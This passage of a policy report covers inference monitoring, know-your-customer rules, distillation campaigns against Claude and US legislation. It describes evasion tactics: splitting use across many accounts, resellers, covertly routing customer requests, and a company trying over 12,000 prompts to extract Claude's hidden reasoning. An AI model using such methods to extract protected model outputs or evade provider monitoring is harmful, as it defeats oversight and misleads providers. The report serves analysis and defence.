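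Inference customers are harder to separate by compute use, and Egan and Heim leave inference outside the scheme's scope. A customer using a billion tokens a day on a model with 70 billion parameters would need almost 200 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold low enough to catch that customer within a month would be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which a company running a popular app could easily pass. API customers can also sign up online without speaking to anyone, so full ownership checks would cost far more relative to each customer's spending.

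When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers began breaking large sums into smaller ones, and Congress later made this a crime. A compute customer could similarly stay under a threshold by dividing its work among accounts or providers. Egan and Heim expect each provider to look for a single customer behind several accounts, as many probably do already to enforce their own terms. To spot a customer who uses several providers, those providers would have to share information, which competition law may restrict. Cryptographic methods could reduce how much they need to share by letting two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others.

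Inference is easier to split across accounts than training. The parts of a training run have to exchange data constantly, or at least pass the model from one stage to the next, while 10,000 separate questions to a model can come from 10,000 accounts. Legal duties to identify inference customers would have to account for this difference.

### What model providers record

Model providers can more easily notice large inference users because they measure the use itself. Ansari's *Beyond Training*, from September 2026, is the most systematic survey of what they could do and covers twenty mechanisms. Six monitor use, seven verify that records or outputs are genuine, and seven restrict what customers or models can do.

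Ansari rated each of the twenty mechanisms on a four-point scale, using academic papers and the product documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Fifteen were "currently deployable", meaning that at least one major provider already used the basic technology commercially. Two needed two to three years of further work, two needed more fundamental research, and one was speculative. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed exactly on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two. That is reasonable agreement for a small sample, but the ratings depend heavily on the companies' own descriptions of their products.

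The six monitoring mechanisms vary a lot in how much they would reveal about a large user:

- **Counting tokens.** All four companies record the tokens that go into and come out of each request, because they charge for them. This is the most direct measure of volume.
- **Counting reasoning and reused text.** Providers separately count the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. They also count text that they have stored from an earlier request and do not need to process again. A high share of reused text suggests that a program is sending the same long instructions repeatedly.
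- **Identifying accounts and tracing requests.** Providers link each request to an account and keep logs for investigators. Anthropic also collects identity documents in some circumstances, but the ordinary checks fall short of what a bank does.
- **Recording location.** Providers can record which region handled a request. This shows where the service accepted or routed it, not which chips did the work.
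- **Logging which experts a model uses.** In a mixture-of-experts model, the choice of experts may differ between, say, programming and recalling facts, so logs of those choices could reveal the kind of work without anyone reading the text. The models generate this information internally, but none of the four companies offers it to customers or regulators.
- **Measuring energy per request.** No provider offers this. It is the mechanism Ansari calls speculative, although data centres already have power meters.

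The restrictions include output filters, permissions for agents' actions, and limits on how fast a customer can use a model. At the time of Ansari's survey, Anthropic's lowest paid tier allowed 30,000 input tokens a minute, or 43 million a day. The highest allowed up to 10 million a minute, or 14.4 billion a day. Such limits slow down a new customer, but they would hardly inconvenience an established company, whose large orders the provider wants.

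A mechanism that is "currently deployable" may still fail against someone trying to evade it, so Ansari also rated every mechanism against four kinds of adversary (the model's developer, the company deploying it, the user, and someone who fine-tunes it), each with low, medium or high capability. Thirteen of the twenty were adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, six against a user with moderate resources, and three against a user with the resources of a state.

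No mechanism was adequate against a state that deploys the model itself. Seventeen were inadequate, and three gave partial protection. Such a state can run the model in its own data centre, where it controls the logs, filters and limits. Any company that runs an open-weight model itself has the same control on a smaller scale.

### Checking that the records are true

A regulator who relied on a provider's records would want to know that the provider had not altered them. Heim and colleagues note that altered records are a particular concern when the AI developer owns the data centre or has close financial ties to its owner, because both profit from fast development and have a reason to misreport together.

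One solution is secure hardware, a chip that can run a model in an isolated area and produce a signed statement of exactly which software and weights it loaded. An outsider can check the signature without seeing the customer's text. Nvidia's H100 supports this, but none of the four companies in Ansari's survey offers it for ordinary API requests. Ansari estimates that they could within two to three years. A more ambitious version, which still needs research, would attach a certificate to every answer, linking it to the exact input and model that produced it.

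A zero-knowledge proof would do a similar job through mathematics. The provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its model and supplies each answer with a proof that this model produced it. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights or the prompt. Researchers have done this for small models, but proofs for the largest models would take orders of magnitude more time and computation than is commercially practical.

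Two of the companies, Anthropic and Google, already sign parts of a model's reasoning so that they can detect whether a customer altered those parts before sending them back. The signatures don't protect a regulator against tampering by the provider.

All these methods verify what a computer did. They could show a regulator that a provider ran the model it had declared, but not who wanted the answer or why.

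### From a bill to chip-hours

Suppose a customer spends $150,000 in a month on Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion parameters per token. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, and suppose it charges $3 per million input tokens. By the 2N rule, each token takes about 2.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP. An H100 running at 30 per cent of its peak speed does about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour.

The bill alone does not determine the number of tokens, because input tokens cost less than output tokens. The table shows the cases of all input, all output, and three input tokens for every output token.

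| What the customer bought | Tokens | FLOP | H100-hours | H100s busy all month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only output | 10 billion | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 1,900 | 3 |
| Three input tokens per output token | 25 billion | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 4,800 | 7 |
| Only input | 50 billion | 1.0 × 10²² | 9,600 | 13 |

The real number of chip-hours would probably be higher, since writing tokens one at a time uses a chip less efficiently than reading them. At the earlier estimate of 660 tokens per second per chip, the output in the middle row would take about 2,600 chip-hours by itself, over twice what the table assumes for it. Reused input would lower the figure, because it takes little new computation.

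The model provider can calculate how much compute a customer uses because it knows the number of tokens of each type and the size of its model. An outsider who sees only the bill can estimate the compute only to within a five-fold range, and for most closed models does not know the number of parameters either. The bill is also a poor guide to compute. Renting 4,800 H100-hours at $2 each would cost under $10,000, and the remaining $140,000 has to cover idle chips, staff, model development and any profit.

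A compute provider would hardly notice seven busy chips, and it would also have to estimate tokens from chip-hours, not chip-hours from tokens. A customer who rents 64 H100s for a month gets 46,000 chip-hours and pays about $92,000. The chips could generate up to about 110 billion tokens with Kimi K3, and many more with a smaller model, but they might have been idle for half the month. The provider could narrow the range by measuring how busy the chips were, but it could not convert the result into tokens without knowing the model.

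A provider that knows the exact token count still can't tell from it what the tokens are for. The 25 billion tokens in the middle row could come from a chatbot with about 560,000 users, each reading and writing 1,500 tokens a day. They could also come from a developer collecting answers to train another model. The 6.25 billion output tokens are more than the 4.3 billion that DeepSeek used to train its student models. To detect that kind of copying, the provider needs other evidence, such as the content of the requests or links between accounts.

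The customer may not be the end user. If a company builds an app on someone else's model, the model provider sees one large account and may know nothing about the people who use the app. Similarly, a reseller buys access in bulk and sells it to customers whose names only the reseller knows. The provider could require these companies to identify their own users, but it would have to trust or audit their answers.

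A provider's bill covers only what the customer does through that provider. A company might use a closed model for its hardest problems and run an open-weight model on its own machines for everything else. Buying chips and electricity for those machines leaves records, but no provider has a count of the tokens they process.

### How much should providers keep?

A model provider can check each request as it arrives and then delete it. But some misuse is visible only across many requests that each look harmless, and an investigator can look for such patterns later only if someone has kept the text.

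How long providers keep logs depends on the company and the contract. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days by default to detect abuse. OpenAI lets approved customers exclude their text from those logs or choose "zero data retention", under which it does not keep their content. Google usually keeps logs for 90 days, but 60 days for certain advanced models. Zero retention appeals to hospitals, banks, law firms and others with confidential data, so customers who ask for it often have good reasons.

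In June 2026, Anthropic said it would keep all prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days, including when customers reached the models through another company's cloud. Businesses objected that they could not use the models with sensitive information. By September, Anthropic was backing away from the requirement (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*).

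Its replacement combines automated monitoring with an option that lets customers keep the stored data in cloud infrastructure they control. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. The text would still exist, but a dishonest customer could be harder to investigate if that customer holds the evidence.

OpenAI chose a different design. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a system that looks for signs of misuse across related requests and sends the company only a narrowly defined warning, while preserving zero retention. If it works, it would remove much of the conflict between privacy and monitoring. But the designers must decide in advance which patterns to look for, and once the text is deleted, nobody can search it for kinds of misuse discovered later.

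A provider that cannot read the text of requests still has metadata, such as their number, timing and length. Suppose an account sends 20,000 requests a day, evenly spaced through the night, all starting with the same 3,000 tokens. This pattern would show that a program was sending them. If five more accounts behaved the same way and paid with the same card, the provider could reasonably conclude that one customer controlled all six. But it could not tell whether the program was translating product descriptions or collecting another model's answers.

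Metadata can also reveal private information, such as when a company is about to launch a product or what hours a person works. Ansari says that monitoring individual requests is more like communications surveillance than financial reporting, and that it is unresolved whether laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation allow monitoring detailed enough to be effective.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* suggests combining weak signals before anyone reads a customer's text. The provider could inspect the relevant logs only if an automated filter flagged possibly dangerous content and the account also showed an unusual burst of computation. Activity that fitted the known work of a verified customer would be exempt. For instance, a security company that had registered as such could search software for flaws without triggering an inspection each time.

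This would expose far fewer customers than routine reading, and it makes good use of identity checks, which alone don't show what a customer is doing. But it requires a filter with access to the text, so it suits companies that run the model for their customers. A compute provider that rents out bare chips would need new forms of confidential computing that could check the content without revealing it. Even then, according to the paper, monitoring on the necessary scale would probably not be legally or commercially viable.

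## How well has monitoring detected large-scale distillation?

Model providers have a commercial reason to look for customers who buy a model's outputs to train a rival. In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reported finding such customers. Their reports show that a provider can uncover very large distillation campaigns from its own records, but they do not show how many it misses.

### Anthropic's report of February 2026

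In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting outputs from its model Claude to train their own models. It counted over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Skills the requests targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading answers for reinforcement learning |
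| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using software tools, coding, data analysis, understanding images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers, who run large networks of accounts under false identities. One reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

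The average account had fewer than 700 exchanges. Even at 25,000 tokens per exchange, that is about 17 million tokens. Ansari found that Anthropic's lowest paid tier let a customer send more than twice that in a day, so a limit on each account's volume would have detected very little. Usage did vary, however. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

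Coordination between accounts was the main signal. A request to analyse some data and explain the reasoning looks harmless by itself, but it looks suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also followed identical patterns, sent requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods.

Anthropic used other evidence to work out who was behind the accounts: internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic says it used the metadata to trace accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and that metadata also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of the MiniMax activity also fitted that company's published product plans.

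Anthropic expresses high confidence in all three attributions, but outsiders cannot check them because its report does not include the underlying records. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. The early detection is good evidence that monitoring can find a campaign in time to act, although this one still reached 13 million exchanges.

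### Larger campaigns after February

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
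| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The total of about 190 million is nearly 12 times February's. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but bans and bad publicity clearly did not stop Moonshot or DeepSeek. Bans did not stop Alibaba either. It quickly switched to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic closed the first, which had nearly 5,000.

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. If each exchange had 10,000 tokens, that was nearly 30 billion tokens a day in total but an average of under 9 million per account. Even in the largest campaign Anthropic has measured, each account could therefore have stayed within an ordinary customer's limits.

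Some of the newer campaigns were probably harder to recognise from the text of the requests. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, gave the customers Claude's answers and kept exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six a day per account. The requests came from people doing real work, so they would not have had the repetitive structure that helped reveal the February campaigns.

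A company can also obtain a model's answers without sending its own requests. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. It also says MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect exchanges between the reseller's customers and Claude. The requests in these cases come from ordinary users and contain no sign that someone will later train a model on the answers.

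Resellers also make it harder to tell one customer from another. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A large network of linked accounts may be used for something other than distillation. In April, a Chinese app studio with resold access used Claude to write roughly 2.36 million messages for fake dating profiles in two weeks, several times the number of exchanges in Xiaomi's campaign.

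Anthropic has responded partly by making Claude's outputs less useful for training, and Claude now gives only a summary of its reasoning. One company tried more than 12,000 ways of extracting the full reasoning. Most failed, but the company then used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

Stronger safeguards at one provider can also send distillers to another. Z.ai first tried to distill cyber skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. It then turned to another American company's leading model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Anthropic says Z.ai chose these two models because it judged their safeguards weaker. Providers can reduce this problem by sharing what they find, and Anthropic says it gives technical indicators to other AI companies and cloud providers.

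### Reports from OpenAI, Google and the US government

OpenAI had made similar accusations in a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on China on 12 February. It said DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to evade its defences, according to Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models automatically, according to the memo as quoted in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

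Suspicions of large-scale distillation go back at least to 2024, when, Just Security reports, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API. OpenAI gives its own account of who was involved in its memo to lawmakers, but it is describing a competitor.

Google published its own findings on the same day as the memo. TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts* reports that Google found a group of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make its Gemini model reveal its reasoning. Google says its systems recognised the prompts in real time and reduced the risk, according to longform.social's *Google fears massive attempt to clone Gemini AI through model extraction* (2026). MiniMax's campaign was about 130 times as large, so a provider can evidently detect much smaller campaigns, at least when the requests share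 an unusual aim.

Google did not name a suspect but attributed most of the distillation attempts on Gemini to private companies and researchers around the world, according to TechBriefly's *Google Gemini targeted by massive distillation attack to clone AI logic* (2026).

On 8 September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models since late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

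A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. The agencies may have their own intelligence, but the American providers hold the request logs, so the advisory is probably not fully independent confirmation of what the providers had reported.

### How often would a detector be right?

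Neither of Anthropic's accounts of these campaigns gives an error rate for its detectors. Even if the rate is low, most flags could be wrong, as with detecting hidden training.

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to distillers. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 900 distillers' accounts and 9,990 innocent ones, so only about 8 per cent of the flagged accounts would belong to distillers.

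Now suppose that all the accounts fall into groups of ten, linked by something such as a shared payment card. There are 100 groups of distillers and 99,900 innocent groups. The provider acts only when the detector flags at least three accounts in a group. The result depends on whether the detector's mistakes within a group are independent of each other:

| What the provider examines | Distillers flagged | Innocent customers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
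|---|---|---|---|
| Single accounts | 900 accounts | 9,990 accounts | 8% |
| Groups of ten, independent mistakes | 100 groups | 11 groups | 90% |
| Groups of ten, identical results within each group | 90 groups | 999 groups | 8% |

If false flags occur independently, an innocent group of accounts has only about a 0.01 per cent chance of receiving three or more. But a translation company might run the same program on ten accounts, and whatever made one look like distillation would probably do the same to the rest. In that case, ten flags would be no stronger evidence of distillation than one.

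Grouping can still help if innocent customers rarely have linked accounts. Suppose all the distillers' accounts are linked in groups of ten, but only 2 per cent of innocent accounts are, which makes 1,998 innocent groups. If the provider examines only linked accounts, and every account in a group still gets the same result, it flags 90 groups of distillers and about 20 innocent ones. About 82 per cent of the flagged groups are then distillers. Most of the evidence here comes from the links, so a distiller who avoids leaving them would escape detection.

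A real network can also mix these groups. A reseller's accounts may serve a distiller, a fraudster and many people who simply live where Claude is not sold. Finding the network does not show which of them sent a particular request. Anthropic may still be justified in closing the accounts, since reselling access breaks its rules whatever the customers are doing.

The accuracy a detector needs depends on what the provider does with a flagged account. When Anthropic sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can ask the customer to prove their identity, and it bans the account if they fail to. Most honest customers flagged by mistake lose a few minutes, though some may not want to hand over identity documents.

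The US agencies suggested a riskier approach, altering the answers given to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. With the single-account detector above, 11 of every 12 customers who received altered answers would be ordinary customers flagged by mistake. They would not know to complain, so the provider would also be slow to discover its mistakes.

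### Did Moonshot copy Fable 5?

The most prominent accusation concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3. On 22 July 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale, covert distillation from Claude Fable 5. Chow (2026) notes in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that he presented no evidence that K3 had learned from Fable's outputs.

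Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes AI experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that a model's outputs are not copyrighted.

Xian's dates are incomplete. scaling01 puts Fable's launch 37 days before K3's, and 1 July was probably when Fable returned after the US government had suspended access. Distillers could therefore also have used Fable for a short time in June.

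Fifteen days is too short to train K3 from scratch, but it could be enough to fine-tune a nearly finished model. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so one pass through 100 billion tokens of Fable's text would take about 6.2 × 10²² FLOP. A thousand H100s could do that in about two and a half days at 30 per cent of peak speed. Moonshot would also have had to collect and filter the text, then test the model, so the work would have been possible but rushed. Nobody has published evidence that it happened. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert considers it likely that Fable had no effect on K3.

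There is more evidence that Moonshot used older Claude models. Anthropic says Moonshot passed customer requests to Claude, the vast majority of them to Opus. The campaign ran from May to July, when Moonshot was presumably finishing K3. But Anthropic says only that Moonshot used the exchanges to train "its models", without naming K3.

Some Chinese models also generate replies that identify them as Claude, which Lambert attributes to fine-tuning on Claude's output. This suggests that their training data contains such output but doesn't show how it got there. A company might have collected it through fraudulent accounts, bought it from a reseller or picked it up from web pages, as DeepSeek says happened with OpenAI's text.

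China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations as baseless. In its statement, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, it pointed to the short interval between the models' releases. It also accused the United States of a double standard, saying that many American companies distil from Chinese models. The statement predates Anthropic's detailed findings about Opus and does not address them.

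### How much did the campaigns contribute?

The campaigns collected enough text to affect a model's training. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have gathered 100 billion tokens, which works out at about 7,700 per exchange. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* puts the total for MiniMax and Moonshot at 150 to 400 billion tokens, based on researcher Nathan Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model Lambert worked on, contained 20 billion tokens.

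Alibaba's campaign would have produced 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens at the same 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. But token counts overstate how much new training text a company gains. Z.ai, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

Lambert accepted in February that this much data could meaningfully improve a model, but did not consider it a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' success. One reason is that reinforcement learning, which relies mostly on the model's own answers, has become a larger part of training. Another is that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Researchers who publish their methods have found it hard to improve student models by switching to stronger teachers, and some smaller models have been surprisingly good teachers.

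Lambert also judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. That was reasonable for the February figure, but Anthropic later counted 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks. The general argument about reinforcement learning still holds because it does not depend on the size of the campaigns.

Beren (2026) makes a similar argument in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. A teacher's text gives the student a good starting point for reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek showed with an early version of R1 that a model can learn to reason without such text. Chinese companies could also pay human experts to write examples, as American companies do. Beren works for Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs, and says the company does so because it is much cheaper than hiring people.

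The newsletter Interconnected expresses less confidence that human experts could quickly replace distillation. Its author visited most of China's leading AI companies and found no full-fledged industry supplying them with expert-written data. One team had tried Chinese vendors and found the quality poor. The author still expects such an industry to develop if there is demand, which would make losing access to American models only a temporary setback.

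The author also thought that small companies such as Moonshot relied on distillation more than Alibaba or Xiaomi, which can draw on data from their other businesses. Anthropic's September report makes this less convincing, since Alibaba ran the largest campaign. Alibaba may have needed the data less, but it evidently still found distillation worthwhile.

Anthropic and the US agencies think the campaigns matter much more. The agencies call distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build their models. They say the widely quoted $5.6 million cost of training DeepSeek's model leaves out the cost of the data it obtained through distillation. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation produced large gains in coding, reasoning and agentic skills from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also found that distillation could help a model gain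 dangerous biological or cyber skills even when the text contained little about those subjects.

That last finding would matter for safety, because Claude's safeguards do not pass to the student model. But Anthropic gives no figures for these experiments. It also competes with the accused companies and campaigns for export controls on chips, so independent researchers should try to repeat the experiments.

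The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is a rough check on how much distillation helps. The lag has grown since January 2025, although the agencies say distillation continued throughout. Distillation has therefore not been enough to close it, but the lag might have been much wider without distillation. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the collected text, but only the accused companies have everything needed to do that.

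How much Chinese developers depend on American models would matter most if the leading American companies slowed down. While those companies keep releasing better models, distillation may shorten Chinese developers' lag by some months. If the companies paused and Chinese developers depended on new American models, Chinese progress would slow too. mtslive argues in *America First* that the United States might then be able to slow AI development worldwide without a treaty, but calls the idea speculative. If Chinese developers can make most of the progress themselves, they would continue and might take the lead. mtslive suggests measuring how much of each new model's ability comes from American ones.

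### Campaigns that nobody detected

Providers can count only the campaigns they find. Anthropic's February report may have been incomplete. The US agencies say Alibaba was already distilling Claude in late 2025, but the report did not mention Alibaba. If the agencies are right, either Anthropic had not yet traced those requests to Alibaba or it chose not to publish what it knew.

Anthropic's September report names seven companies and the agencies' advisory names six, with five on both lists. This overlap is only weak evidence that few companies have been missed. A standard method for estimating the size of a hidden population multiplies the lengths of two lists and divides by the overlap. Here, 7 × 6 ÷ 5 is about eight, the number of companies already named. But the method assumes that the lists are independent, and the agencies probably relied partly on information from the American companies.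 A distiller that hides well would also be missing from both lists.

Distillation is especially hard to count when it uses the methods that Anthropic attributes to SenseTime and MiniMax, because the provider sees users' conversations but not their later sale. Zero data retention can also hide the text. Anthropic describes a platform for life-science researchers that used a zero-data-retention service to conceal what its customers were asking. No model provider can see distillation from an open-weight teacher that a company runs on its own chips. Lambert suggests that open models may be easier to distil from, so blocking access to Claude could push developers towards teachers that nobody monitors.

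A provider could measure part of what it misses by secretly running test campaigns against its own monitoring team. If the team found 12 of 20, the provider would have a rough detection rate for campaigns of that kind. The rate would not apply to methods that the testers had not thought of.

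## Should large inference users have to be identified and reported?

Model providers have looked for distillers voluntarily, because distillers help their competitors. A law could instead require providers to identify their largest customers and report some of them to the government. The compute thresholds now in force don't cover inference, as Ansari points out. The American measures that affect inference mostly concern Chinese companies renting chips or foreign companies copying American models, and none would require a provider to report a customer simply for running models on a large scale.

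| Measure | Stage reached | Does it reach inference? |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's customer-identification proposal | Proposed in January 2024, unfinished when the Biden administration ended | Identity checks would cover it, but reports would cover only training |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House in January 2026, awaiting a Senate vote in late July | Yes, though the House version reaches further |
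| Cloud Security Act | Introduced in June 2026 | Possibly, through voluntary reports |
| Commerce Department's remote-access rule | Issued in November 2026 | Apparently, for certain foreign companies that rent many chips |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Approved by a House committee in April 2026 | Only where the customer is collecting training data |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Announced in October 2026 | Only through voluntary guidance on distillation |

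### Renting chips from abroad

The 2024 proposal came closest to a general know-your-customer scheme. It would have required American companies that rent out computing power to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Because the proposal covered services on which customers run software they choose, it would have applied to a foreigner who rented chips to run an open-weight model, but not to one who bought answers through an API. The Commerce Department had not adopted it by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the reports on training.

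Congress has since concentrated on export controls. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that these have not generally stopped a customer in China from using a chip in Malaysia over the internet. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, cites reports that China could rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, and says this would increase China's advanced AI compute by about 60 per cent. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China already had the equivalent of about two million H100s, so the increase would be closer to a third.

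The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require licences when any foreign person uses a controlled item over a network. The House text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), applies if the department decides that the use could seriously threaten national security, and it covers negligent as well as deliberate access. The bill does not require cloud companies to identify their customers, but a company that could be penalised for carelessness would have a strong reason to identify them.

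Which inference users the bill covers depends on which version becomes law. The Senate version covers only rented infrastructure, such as bare chips. It would cover a company that rents chips to run a model for surveillance or hacking, but not one that uses the same model through an API. The House version appears to cover finished software as well, including APIs. IAPS recommends an intermediate version that would cover rented infrastructure and managed services on which customers train or run their own models.

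The House version would also settle whether the government can restrict people who use a model remotely without receiving its weights. The government's June order to Anthropic relied on controls meant for military and intelligence users, and IAPS considers it unclear whether those controls cover remote users. Clear authority over remote use would let the government cut off foreign customers of any American model, so Congress would need to decide how far that power should go.

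The Commerce Department has issued a rule that the Select Committee on the CCP welcomed, in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), as a way to keep Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. The rule requires a licence for "significant" compute, which seems to include inference as well as training. To comply, data centres have to know where their large customers are headquartered, so in practice they have to check those customers' identities.

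Companies may contest the department's authority. When Senator McCormick's office (2025) announced the Senate bill in December 2025, it said the department had "no authority to require a license" for such access. Cloud companies had also built their compliance systems on the understanding, nearly twenty years old, that providing computing power is not an export, according to the law blog post *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). However, the new rule may not need the powers in the bill, because it restricts what data centres do with their chips.

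The Cloud Security Act would take a lighter approach. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that the bill would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. This would help companies that already want to report, but do little about those that would rather keep a profitable customer.

### The distillation bill

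On 22 April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The next day, the White House's science office released a memorandum on foreign distillation, NSTM-4, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The memorandum treats large-scale foreign distillation as a threat to national security and existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets as inadequate, according to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026). In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft".

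The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, would punish "model extraction attacks", which it defines as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to build or improve another model. The attacker must also have got round an access restriction, used false or unauthorised credentials, or broken terms of service that forbid training on the outputs. A foreign company that signed up under its own name could therefore commit an "attack" just by breaking those terms.

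Under the bill, officials could infer the purpose of the requests from their volume, timing and coordination, their focus on particular skills, the use of several accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic described largely the same signs in February. Officials could therefore use inference records to help decide who faces sanctions, but the bill sets no volume of use at which a provider must start looking for these signs. Providers would share their findings with the Commerce Department voluntarily and in confidence.

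The State Department would have 180 days to identify who had carried out such attacks, and would publish a list of them. Officials would then decide whether to put companies responsible for later attacks on the Entity List, which restricts their purchases of American technology. The President could also freeze their assets in the United States. The same penalties could apply to foreign resellers that knowingly sell accounts to customers whom the model's owner excludes because of their location.

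The bill's scope is odd for a law about Chinese competition. Its definition of an "entity of concern" covers only foreign persons, including any foreign company that carries out an extraction attack, so a French start-up could end up on the list but an American one that did the same thing could not. The bill also protects only closed models owned by Americans.

Some experts object that terms of service are private contracts, which differ between companies and can change often. A provider could change who is liable to federal sanctions by rewriting its terms. According to 何, critics would limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, which would spare the French start-up if it used its real name. They also want a public summary of the evidence against each company on the list. The original bill does not require one, and it forbids the State Department to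 publish a provider's confidential information without permission, so a listed company might never see the records that its American competitor supplied.

The committee amended the bill before approving it by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that carrying out the bill would cost $35 million by 2031. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged the federal government to pass it.

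A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, followed in October. It would direct NIST, the government's standards agency, to write voluntary guidance for preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, notes that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that has helped open models develop. That definition could be useful even though the guidance would be voluntary, because providers now decide for themselves which customers count as attackers.

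### What should trigger a check?

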